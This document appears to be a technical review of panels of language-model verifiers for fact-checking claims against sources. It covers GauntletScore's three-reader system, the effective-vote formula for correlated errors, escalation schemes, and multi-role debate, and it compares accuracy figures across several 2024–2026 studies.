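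Poor evidence can make a model less accurate than no evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It was right on 81.0% with no evidence, 38.1% with passages from a simple word-matching search, and 87.3% with the annotators' evidence. Part of the drop probably comes from the change of question, because the prompt allowed the answer "not enough evidence." That may be a fair verdict on irrelevant passages, but it counts as a mistake if the benchmark labels the claim false. The sample is small, but a drop of 27 correct answers is too large to be due to chance.

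A verifier may also ignore the source and answer from memory. *InteGround* (2025) found that language models often judged a claim to be supported when part of the necessary evidence was missing, apparently because they filled the gap with what they already knew. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes verifiers that kept their verdict after the supporting evidence had been removed. One example comes from Llama-3-8B, a predecessor of a model in JuryProbe's panel. If several verifiers fall back on memory, they can again make the shared mistakes that the source should prevent.

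Panels with complete evidence can still err together when the evidence is mixed. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a panel of three models judged 150 claims with evidence on both sides. The panel could answer "conflicting," and its instructions explained when to do so, but it still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 28 claims (18.7%).

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten models from eight families identical evidence for 215 claims that the benchmarks label as supported or refuted. On 26 of them, at least seven of the ten models ended up with "not enough information." Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check in this test whether the evidence was sufficient, so for some of these claims it may not have been. If it was sufficient, at least seven models ended up with the same wrong verdict on each claim even though they had the source.

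## Three readers and a rule for contradictions: GauntletScore on 29,320 claims

GauntletScore uses current commercial models, unlike JuryProbe's panel of small open ones. Its rule is also more elaborate than a majority vote and counts a contradiction only if two verifiers agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the system, tested it on 29,320 human-labeled claims. It scored higher than two of its three verifiers, and about the same as the third and as the best single models on a public leaderboard.

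### How the system weighs answers

Hobbs and Hinson call the verifiers readers. Readers A and B are decision models. They give a probability for each permitted answer to a closed question and write no text, so they are fast and cheap. Reader C is a general-purpose frontier model that costs more per call. The three come from different providers, which Hobbs and Hinson don't name.

A fast model first identifies the type of claim and what needs checking. The system then turns each part of the claim into a closed question. For example, the claim that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 after ten years of work might become one question about the year it opened and another about how long the work took. Readers A and B also judge the whole claim against the whole document. GauntletScore stores every answer with its reader, source and strength.

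A fixed formula combines the answers, starting from even odds that the claim is supported and multiplying them by a likelihood ratio for each answer. This ratio is how many times more often a reader gives that answer when a claim is supported than when it isn't. If a reader says "yes" to 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 for a "yes" and 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7 for a "no." GauntletScore limits how far any one answer can move the odds, and a partial answer moves them less than a full one.

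Hobbs and Hinson keep the real ratios and limits secret, so this example uses invented numbers. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 3. A "no" would divide them by 7, but the limit reduces the divisor to 5.

| Answers from three readers | Odds | Probability of support |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 96% |
| Two yes, one no, if the no counts | 3 × 3 / 5 = 1.8 | 64% |
| Two yes, one no, if the no doesn't count | 3 × 3 = 9 | 90% |
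| One yes, two no | 3 / (5 × 5) = 0.12 | 11% |

The contradiction rule explains the difference between the second and third rows. A single "no" doesn't change the odds set by the two "yes" answers, but when two readers answer "no", both answers count.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the answers are independent. If two web pages reprint the same press release, the second adds no new evidence, so GauntletScore counts evidence with a shared origin once. This rule doesn't help when two readers misread the same sentence in the same way.

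A claim holds only if all its parts hold. If the system simply multiplied the parts' percentages, a claim with two parts at 90% each would reach only 81%. The final result is a level such as "Confirmed," "Probably true" or "Leans true." In the test, only "Confirmed" counted as supported, so the system combined a lenient rule for contradictions with a strict one for acceptance.

### The benchmark and the single run

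LLM-AggreFact, published in 2024, combines eleven datasets in which people labeled whether a document supports a claim. The claims come from sources such as news summaries, meeting summaries and long answers to questions. A system's score is the simple average of its balanced accuracy on each dataset. The 358 claims in WiCE, which tests Wikipedia sentences against the pages they cite, therefore count as much in total as the 16,371 in RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers and summaries. Developers can evaluate their own models and submit the results to the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

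Hobbs and Hinson chose the system's rules on a separate development set and froze them before the first test claim. They had also committed to a stopping plan, and the test script would not start if anyone had changed the plan. The system checked each test claim once, in random order, and nobody read individual results until the final score was fixed. These precautions rule out tuning on the test claims. The system scored 80.07% on the development claims used to build it, 79.26% on fresh claims and 79.51% on the test, so the rules were not badly overfitted.

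The test covered only part of the product, because web search was switched off and the supplied document was the only source. Hobbs and Hinson released the verdict on every claim but not the system, so others can check the score but can't repeat the run. The test labels are public, so any of the readers may have been trained on them.

### A tie with the best single models

GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 79.51% (95% confidence interval 78.47% to 80.53%). On the same claims, it scored 1.66 points higher than Reader A (0.80 to 2.53) and 2.17 points higher than Reader B (1.29 to 3.06). The best single model on the leaderboard, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45%, a statistical tie with GauntletScore.

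The leads over Readers A and B may overstate the value of the panel. Hobbs and Hinson scored each reader on one question per claim, and at the fixed threshold of 0.5 both readers accepted too many unsupported claims. A higher threshold would have made them stricter and might have raised their balanced accuracy without a panel.

Reader C was a stronger competitor. After the main run, Hobbs and Hinson gave it 2,992 of the test claims, 272 from each dataset. GauntletScore scored 80.00% on this sample and Reader C scored 79.63%. The gap of 0.37 points has an interval of −0.66 to 1.37, so the sample doesn't show which is better. Reader C gave no readable answer on 13 claims, and these counted as rejections. If all 13 were supported, that could have lowered its score by about half a point.

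### Fewer false rejections than the strictest reader

Similar scores came from different errors on the 2,992 claims:

| | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 17.5% | 22.5% | 80.00% |
| Reader A alone | 10.5% | 32.2% | 78.67% |
| Reader B alone | 11.0% | 33.4% | 77.81% |
| Reader C alone | 20.3% | 20.5% | 79.63% |

GauntletScore's rejection rate for supported claims was 2.7 points lower than Reader C's, and its acceptance rate for unsupported claims was 2.0 points higher. Both differences are statistically significant, and they nearly cancel out in balanced accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson attribute them to the contradiction rule. Reader C is the strictest of the three readers, and the system ignores any contradiction that only Reader C finds, whether or not Reader C is right. This explanation is plausible, but Hobbs and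 Hinson didn't run the system without the rule, so the size of its effect is unknown.

GauntletScore was stricter than Readers A and B. It accepted unsupported claims about ten percentage points less often and rejected supported ones about seven points more often. If three readers with these average rates made independent errors, a simple majority vote would have a balanced accuracy of about 88%, so the actual readers probably erred on many of the same claims.

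Models with equal scores can differ much more in the errors they make. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 2,675 whole responses from RAGTruth. Perplexity's decision model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the responses with unsupported content and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

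Balanced accuracy also hides the effect of the mix of claims. Documents supported 78% of the claims in the full test, and the published rates for each dataset allow a count over all 29,320:

| | GauntletScore | Reader A alone | Reader B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.8% | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Accepted claims that are supported | 94.4% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Rejected claims that are supported | 43.1% | 32.7% | 34.2% |
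| Verdicts that are right | 82.3% | 86.3% | 86.1% |

Each of the two cheap readers alone gave more correct verdicts than GauntletScore's panel. Compared with Reader A, the panel rejected about 570 more unsupported claims, but also about 1,740 more supported ones. On this mix of claims, the panel is the better choice only if accepting an unsupported claim does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a supported one.

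Two extra rules made little difference. One compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document. It rejected 107 of the supported claims (0.47%) and 29 of the unsupported ones (0.45%), so it barely separated the two kinds. The other blocks confirmation when Readers A and B both doubt the whole claim. It rejected 36 supported and 17 unsupported claims.

### Accuracy when two readers are confident

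Readers A and B settled 5,911 claims, a fifth of the total, without Reader C because both rated them supported with high confidence. Of these, 5,837 (98.7%) were in fact supported. On the remaining claims, about 78% of the verdicts were right. Claims with the verdict "accepted" therefore vary widely in reliability, and a user who knows how the readers voted can tell which ones need a second look.

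A verifier's confidence may matter more here than agreement between verifiers. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested a single decision model, TypeSafe's Jev, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set. When they kept only the 35% of claims on which Jev was most confident, 97.1% of those it accepted were supported. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim verification.

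That figure is lower than 98.7%, but only 60% of their claims were supported. A likelihood ratio corrects for the mix of supported and unsupported claims. GauntletScore's two confident readers accepted 25.6% of all supported claims and 1.1% of all unsupported ones, a ratio of about 22, and the ratio for Jev alone is also about 22. The match is partly luck, because Jev's figure is based on roughly 70 accepted claims, two of them wrong. Still, one confident model may sort claims about as well as two. Hobbs and Hinson don't report how often Reader A or B was right when it was confident on its own, which would show whether this is true of their panel.

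When the readers disagreed, the final verdict usually matched Reader C's. Readers A and B together overruled Reader C on only 175 of the roughly 23,400 claims that went to all three, and they were correct on 144 of those. This may be why GauntletScore and Reader C had such similar scores.

### Gains on long articles, losses on Wikipedia sentences

Half of GauntletScore's lead over Reader A comes from one dataset, AggreFact-CNN, which pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy there was 76.5%, compared with 67.1% for Reader A and 70.1% for the best single model on the leaderboard. But GauntletScore caught only 12 more of the dataset's 57 unsupported claims than Reader A did (33 compared with 21). Those 12 claims have a large effect on the average because all eleven datasets have equal weight. Without this dataset, the lead shrinks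 from 1.66 to 0.90 points, which is still significant.

GauntletScore was right on 15 claims in this dataset that Reader A got wrong. In eight of them, it found a single wrong detail by checking the summary one sentence at a time. However, Reader C read each summary whole and still reached 75.0% on the sampled claims, compared with 77.1% for GauntletScore. Much of the gain on these articles therefore seems to come from having a frontier model on the panel. Across all datasets, GauntletScore's lead over Reader A grew from 0.8 points on documents under 200 words to 2.7 points on those of 800 words or more.

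Careful checking of parts lowered accuracy on WiCE. GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported claims and Reader A accepted 88%, so GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 3.9 points lower. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents examine a sample of the errors, and no person checked the agents' findings. They found that most of GauntletScore's own mistakes came from rejecting a fair paraphrase or not confirming a claim because a trivial detail was missing. In 9 of the 16 sampled cases where GauntletScore rejected a supported claim, Readers A and B had both judged the whole claim correctly.

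Requiring every part to hold probably contributes to this, as it did when FActScore's prompt split sentences into eleven claims. The same may have happened on AggreFact-XSum, a set of heavily paraphrased one-sentence summaries. GauntletScore accepted 65% of the supported claims there, and Reader A accepted 77%.

### Learned weights and escalation

GauntletScore ran two of its readers on every claim and the third, Reader C, on about four in five, so it is not a cheap way to match a frontier model. Hobbs and Hinson don't publish the cost per claim, and they blacked out the spending figures in the run log.

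RAIM, a method that Onofri and Di Pietro published in September 2026, uses no frontier model. Hobbs and Hinson describe it as combining ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters with a logistic regression that learns a weight for each model from labeled claims. Logistic regression adds weighted evidence on a log-odds scale, which is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. RAIM differs from GauntletScore mainly in that it learns its weights from data. If two models nearly always agree, the regression can give the pair less total weight, whereas fixed ratios would count their shared judgment twice.

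RAIM scored about 2.9 points lower in balanced accuracy than a frontier model on eight benchmarks, at about 1/64 of the price. It also uses the models' own outputs to test whether the panel is likely to beat its best member. However, someone has to supply labeled claims and refit the weights whenever a model changes.

A second way to save money is to accept a cheap model's verdict when it is confident and escalate to a stronger model otherwise. Do Rosario and Atef combined Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this way. They chose the confidence threshold on one part of the data and scored it on another. The combination's accuracy and escalated share are averages over 200 repetitions.

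| | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Jev, with 30% of claims escalated | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The sample is too small to tell whether the three balanced accuracies differ. The combination cost a third as much as GPT-6 Astra, but it accepted more of the unsupported claims because it kept Jev's confident verdicts. Escalating 31% of the claims at random cost $2.81 and gave a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, also indistinguishable from GPT-6 Astra's. Most of the saving therefore came from sending fewer claims to the expensive model, regardless of which claims were sent.

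Perfect routing, which would escalate exactly the claims that Jev got wrong, would have reached 82.9%. No routing could have corrected the 66 claims that both models got wrong, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both models to accept a claim would hardly have helped. Together they would have accepted 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, compared with 28 for GPT-6 Astra alone, and rejected 12 more supported claims.

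Escalation is least likely to catch the errors that a cheap model makes with confidence, because the system never passes them to a stronger model. The stronger model might not correct them anyway. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general-purpose language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, though it tested models on grading criteria instead of factual claims.

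Liu and colleagues compared escalation with voting, using the same three decision models for both. On the RAGTruth responses, a majority vote was less accurate than the best model alone, since the two weaker models could outvote it. Escalation, which used the best model's decision unless its confidence was low, raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, almost two points above GPT-6 Sol and at a small fraction of its cost. The best version never used the third model on these responses. Liu and colleagues picked the settings on the test data, but choosing them on separate data lowered balanced accuracy by no more than about half a point.

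How much escalation saves depends on the task. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a separate study from Carnegie Mellon University, models chose the better of two answers. With a threshold fixed in advance, Jev passed 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 Astra. The combination cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone and was 0.9 points more accurate. On two new sets where Jev was much weaker, the combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but escalated 74% of the pairs, saving only a quarter of the cost.

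### What the panel adds at equal accuracy

If only the average score matters, Reader C alone would have worked about as well as GauntletScore's panel on the sampled claims. The panel is more useful to someone who has to act on the verdicts, such as an editor, who could spend little time on the one-fifth of claims that two confident readers accepted and check those that went to Reader C more carefully.

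The stored answers also show which part of a claim failed and which reader flagged it, so the editor knows where in the document to look. A single model can give reasons too, but they come from the model whose verdict is in question. Hobbs and Hinson compared only the final labels, so they didn't test whether the stored answers help people find errors.

A panel is also easier to adjust. Counting a contradiction found by only one reader would presumably make GauntletScore reject more unsupported claims, but also more supported ones. Its designers could do this without retraining any model, and they could replace a reader if its provider withdrew the model. But Hobbs and Hinson have published results for only one set of readers and one set of rules so far, and a new combination would need its own test.

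## How many independent votes a panel contains: nine models, and three copies of one

GauntletScore's three readers were wrong about so many of the same claims that together they did only about as well as the best of them. The effective number of votes measures this overlap as the number of fully independent verifiers that would provide as much information as the panel. Kohli calculated that the nine-model panel whose unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time had about two effective votes.

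### From correlation to a number of votes

Give each verifier a score of 1 for every item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right. If a single verifier's score has variance σ², the average score of *n* independent verifiers has variance σ²/*n*. Correlated errors cancel out less. If every pair among *k* verifiers has the same correlation φ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

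Setting this equal to σ²/*n* and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers. With φ = 0, all *k* votes count in full. With φ = 1, the whole panel is worth one vote. The errors of Kohli's nine models had a mean correlation of 0.391 on the main dataset, so

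*n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

As the number of models *k* grows, the number of independent votes *n* approaches 1/φ, where φ is the mean correlation between models. Here that limit is about 2.6. Five of the nine models are worth 1.96 votes on average, so the other four add only 0.22. The limit applies if new models are as correlated with the panel as the existing ones. If the mean correlation were halved to 0.20, nine models would be worth about 3.5 votes.

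A second independent vote does not improve accuracy if the two verifiers are equally accurate and a coin toss settles any disagreement. If each is right with probability *p* on a yes-or-no question, both are right with probability *p*² and they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The pair is therefore right with probability *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*, the same as one verifier. Voting needs at least three independent votes to improve on that.

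### Nine models on sentences that people read differently

Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets in ChaosNLI, where 100 people labeled every item, and counted the most common human label as correct. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it is to choose the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. The panel's nine models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They also judged 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers.

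To predict how well independent voters would do, Kohli measured how often each model confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli then ran a simulation that drew each model's vote at random according to those rates, 10,000 times per item.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best member | Prediction for independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
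| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. It also beat the average member there, which was right 67.5% of the time. Kohli identified the best member by its score on the same items, which gives that member an advantage in the comparison. This could matter for a small lead over the panel, but not for its 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

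All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label, so 29 of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong.

In many of the 51, the panel took the minority reading of an ambiguous sentence, which is a different kind of mistake from accepting a false claim such as a wrong date. Kohli found 36 of them among the third of items on which people disagreed most, and five among the third on which they agreed most. On average, 35% of the human labelers had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

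Ambiguous items reduce the number of independent votes even when labels are drawn independently. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, and they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The nine models were worth about half as many, so they share errors beyond what ambiguity produces. Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

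In Kohli's simulation, difficult items account for only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% when the items are divided more finely. But the simulation measures difficulty by human disagreement, and an item can be hard for every model even when people agree on it. The gap is therefore good evidence that the models tend to make errors on the same items, but weaker evidence of why they do.

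Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the number of independent votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Why better weighting barely helped

Kohli then tried to close the gap by weighting the votes. One method gave each model a weight equal to its accuracy, estimated on separate items. On MNLI the nine accuracies run from 64.4% to 71.8%, and any five of them add up to more than the other four, so these weights can never overturn a majority of five. The method was a weak test of what more sophisticated weighting could do, because it could change the outcome only on the 11 items with tied votes. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%.

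The Dawid–Skene method is a better test. It estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of votes, without labels, and assumes that errors are independent. When several models make the same mistake, it therefore counts their agreement as evidence that they are reliable. The method lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. On AlphaNLI it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 10.5% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent voters. This result is the source of Kohli's finding that stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap.

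A third method used labeled items to give less weight to models whose errors overlap. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%, below that of a plain majority vote. Kohli considers it unstable and leaves it out of the 11% figure.

All three methods give a model the same weight on every item. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, and moving weight from one to the other changes nothing on items both get wrong. No weighting can produce the right label on the 51 items where no model chose it. Kohli expects votes weighted by each model's confidence to face the same limit but did not test them.

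### Newer models and bigger panels

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement with 32 mostly newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On the same three inference datasets, the 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. Solving the formula for φ gives mean correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's nine models. Part of the increase may be because the larger panel includes up to five models from one developer.

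The seven most accurate of the 32 models had a majority accuracy of 85.9% on SNLI and 93.9% on AlphaNLI, well above Kohli's panel. On MNLI they reached only 72.2%, about the same as nine much older models. Disagreement among people, rather than the models' ability, probably limits the score on MNLI.

The count also depends on what the panel is for. Li and colleagues measured how closely the panel's vote shares matched those of the 100 people. The 32 models matched them about as well as 2.3 randomly drawn human labels would on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI, and unlimited similar models would raise these figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0. A separate measure, of how varied the models' deviations from human opinion are, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The count based on right and wrong verdicts is the most relevant for a panel that has to accept or reject claims.

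Models share errors on more than ambiguous sentences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%. Pairs from the same developer agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers.

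Kim and colleagues also had single models grade the others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A second, similar verifier is unlikely to catch this kind of false acceptance.

The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, without access to sources. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

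Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because models fail together. But in their table, the majority beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored 74.6%. Giving equal votes to weak models such as Command R, which scored 57.7%, must also have lowered the panel's score, and they don't report how the strongest few models would have done together.

They also infer that the group collectively knows the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But if 15 models had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions. The 98.4% figure is therefore not evidence that a better voting rule could recover many more correct answers.

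### Choosing members by their errors

A model's developer is a poor guide to which other models make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation averaged about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. The least correlated pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of 0.16. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the number of independent votes fell to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

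Gorbett and colleagues found the same with classifiers that read each model's internal activations instead of its answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

Removing a model can make a panel more accurate. For six of the nine models in Kohli's panel, removing that model alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often erred together with Claude and GPT-4o, raised it by 1.3 points.

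To find better panels, Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and tried every replacement of one or two members, on the three inference datasets and on a set of comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight combinations of panel size and dataset, the best replacement raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. When they instead looked for the most varied panel that was still more accurate than the original, the models they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the ones they added ranked between 15th and 32nd.

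The principle is plausible because a weaker model with different errors can contribute more than another strong one with the same errors. But each search covered thousands of panels and scored them on the same items used to choose them, so some of the gain is luck. A designer would have to confirm the chosen panel's gain on new labeled claims.

### When a single vote can change the result

Adding one very different verifier to a large panel may change few decisions, because a single vote matters only when the panel is almost evenly split. In a panel of seven, changing one vote can reverse a 4–3 decision, but a 5–2 decision would still have at least a 4–3 majority. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, calls the 4–3 items pivotal and measures how much they matter.

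Seven models judged 3,241 solutions to programming problems without running the code. A solution counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests. Shu then replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. The effective number of votes didn't measurably change, even though test results are a different kind of evidence from the models' opinions.

Accuracy changed only on the 525 solutions (16.2%) where the panel had split 4–3. Replacing a randomly chosen vote with the test result raised accuracy on those solutions by 11.2 points. Replacing a vote on the majority side works better, because the test result then decides every 4–3 case. This raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%.

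In 370 of the panel's 569 errors, at least five of the seven models agreed, so no single vote could have corrected them. Spending extra checks only on close votes saves money but, like looking up only disputed claims, misses errors that most of the models share. Following the partial tests on every solution, without the panel, was right 87.6% of the time, so a designer with a check that good should let it decide instead of giving it one vote in seven.

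The comparison somewhat favors the tests because they were part of the full set that defined a correct solution, so they could miss a fault but never reject a correct solution.

Replacing a vote can also lower accuracy. In a companion paper, *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) built panels from seven answers by one model to the same mathematics problem, then replaced one answer's right-or-wrong mark with that of another model's answer. Accuracy on the 4–3 items rose by 24.2 points when the other model was much stronger, and fell by 11.2 points when the two models swapped roles. The loss shrank to an insignificant 0.9 points when the panel voted on the answers instead of the marks, as a real system would.

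Asking the same model for one more answer made no difference, and neither did asking for many more. A single answer was right 64.1% of the time, and the majority of 17 further answers was right 63.9% of the time. The majority of 17 independent votes, each as accurate as a single answer, would have been right almost 90% of the time.

### Three roles for one model

A designer can give copies of a model different roles and have them debate, rather than repeat the same question to each. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tests this on grounded checking, using three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that read the same claim and evidence. The skeptic looks for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepts paraphrase and direct inference, and the domain expert checks that the evidence covers every part of the claim. Each gives a verdict, reads the others' arguments and may then revise it. Fixed rules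 combine the final verdicts, and two matching votes normally decide the result.

Ji compared the panel with a single model, GPT-5 mini, on 1,950 examples from six datasets. Half of the examples in each were supported.

| Dataset | GPT-5 mini alone | Panel | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 (+4.5 to +12.4) |
| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 (+0.8 to +3.5) |
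| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (−0.2 to +4.2) |
| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (−1.9 to +2.9) |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 (−6.9 to −2.0) |

The panel was reliably better on two datasets and reliably worse on one. The gain on Composed means little. Each example in that dataset joins four claims and counts as supported only if all four are supported. The panel accepted just 3.8% of the supported examples, and a system that rejected every example would have scored 50%.

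These differences don't isolate the effect of debate, because the single model and the panel's members were different models. Ji calls this the study's largest limitation. When Ji used a reasoning model as the reference, the reported difference on VitaminC changed from +8.5 to −1.3 points. The −1.3 figure is uncertain, because the scores of 90.9% for the reference and 85.3% for the panel would give a difference of −5.6 points.

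One comparison did keep the model fixed. On WiCE, copies that could read the earlier arguments were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for copies that couldn't. That suggests the exchange helped somewhat, although changing only the order in which the copies spoke moved accuracy between 78.4% and 82.4%.

The second round mostly repeated the first. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything already said, and the median was 0.068 on a scale where 0 means nothing is new. The copies' second-round confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.10.

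Across all datasets, the correlation between the three copies' errors was 0.86 for the advocate and the domain expert, 0.65 for the skeptic and the domain expert, and 0.52 for the skeptic and the advocate. The mean is 0.67, so by Kohli's formula the three copies were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.67) = 1.3 independent votes. Three different models from Kohli's panel were worth 1.7 on average, though on different material. The skeptic differed most from the others, but it could rarely change the result because the advocate and the domain expert usually agreed, and two votes were enough to decide it.

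Better instructions didn't solve this. Ji used an automatic method that learns from failures to rewrite the roles' prompts in seven ways, then tested the versions on 120 new examples. The best version raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2% by correcting seven examples on which the original panel had abstained. The other 49 errors remained under every prompt, and in 40 of them the panel rejected a supported claim. Combining the versions would have gained nothing, because the best one got every example right that any of the others did.

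The 120 examples seem to have been unusually hard, since the panel averaged about 74% across the six datasets. The 49 persistent errors are therefore evidence that prompts alone can't make copies of one model independent, but they aren't a good estimate of how often such a panel fails.

### Finding shared errors without labels

All these counts depend on labeled items, which a system checking new text doesn't have. The test by Gorbett and colleagues needs no labels. It gives two models both a claim and its opposite, but it finds only some of the errors the models share. In their example, both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and the test detects only the 6 in which they also accept the true one.

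The share of double acceptances is therefore a lower limit on shared error, here 6% when the real figure is 10%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other statistic from unlabeled verdicts can raise this limit without further assumptions. They tested the limit on four datasets. On the three containing passages and reviews, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but the limit was only 2% to 11%. On the fourth, which contains short factual statements, less than 3% was false. A panel that never contradicts itself would pass this test however many errors its members shared.

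The limit doesn't show which accepted claims are wrong. To find them, Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activations of both models. Among the 10% of jointly accepted claims that it ranked as most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. The classifier was much less useful on unfamiliar datasets, where its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.66 instead of 0.82.

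The classifier did no better with two models' activations than with one model's. Simple classifiers trained only to tell true claims from false ones did better than either, with an AUROC of 0.90. So the best way to find errors that two verifiers share was to use a more accurate verifier. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which commercial providers don't normally give.

### What a panel can still offer

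*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea of replacing one large judge with several small ones. Its panel, PoLL, consisted of Anthropic's Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Command R from Cohere, the researchers' own company. The panel graded answers to questions against a reference answer. The table gives its agreement with human graders as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

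| Dataset | PoLL | Best member | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.627 |
| TriviaQA | 0.906 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.841 |
| HotpotQA | 0.867 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.830 |

Kohli writes that this study compared panels with their average member. But its tables list every member, and the panel beat the best one on two of the three datasets, by tiny margins. The comparison with GPT-4 also depended on the wording of the prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. The panel cost about an eighth to a seventh as much as GPT-4.

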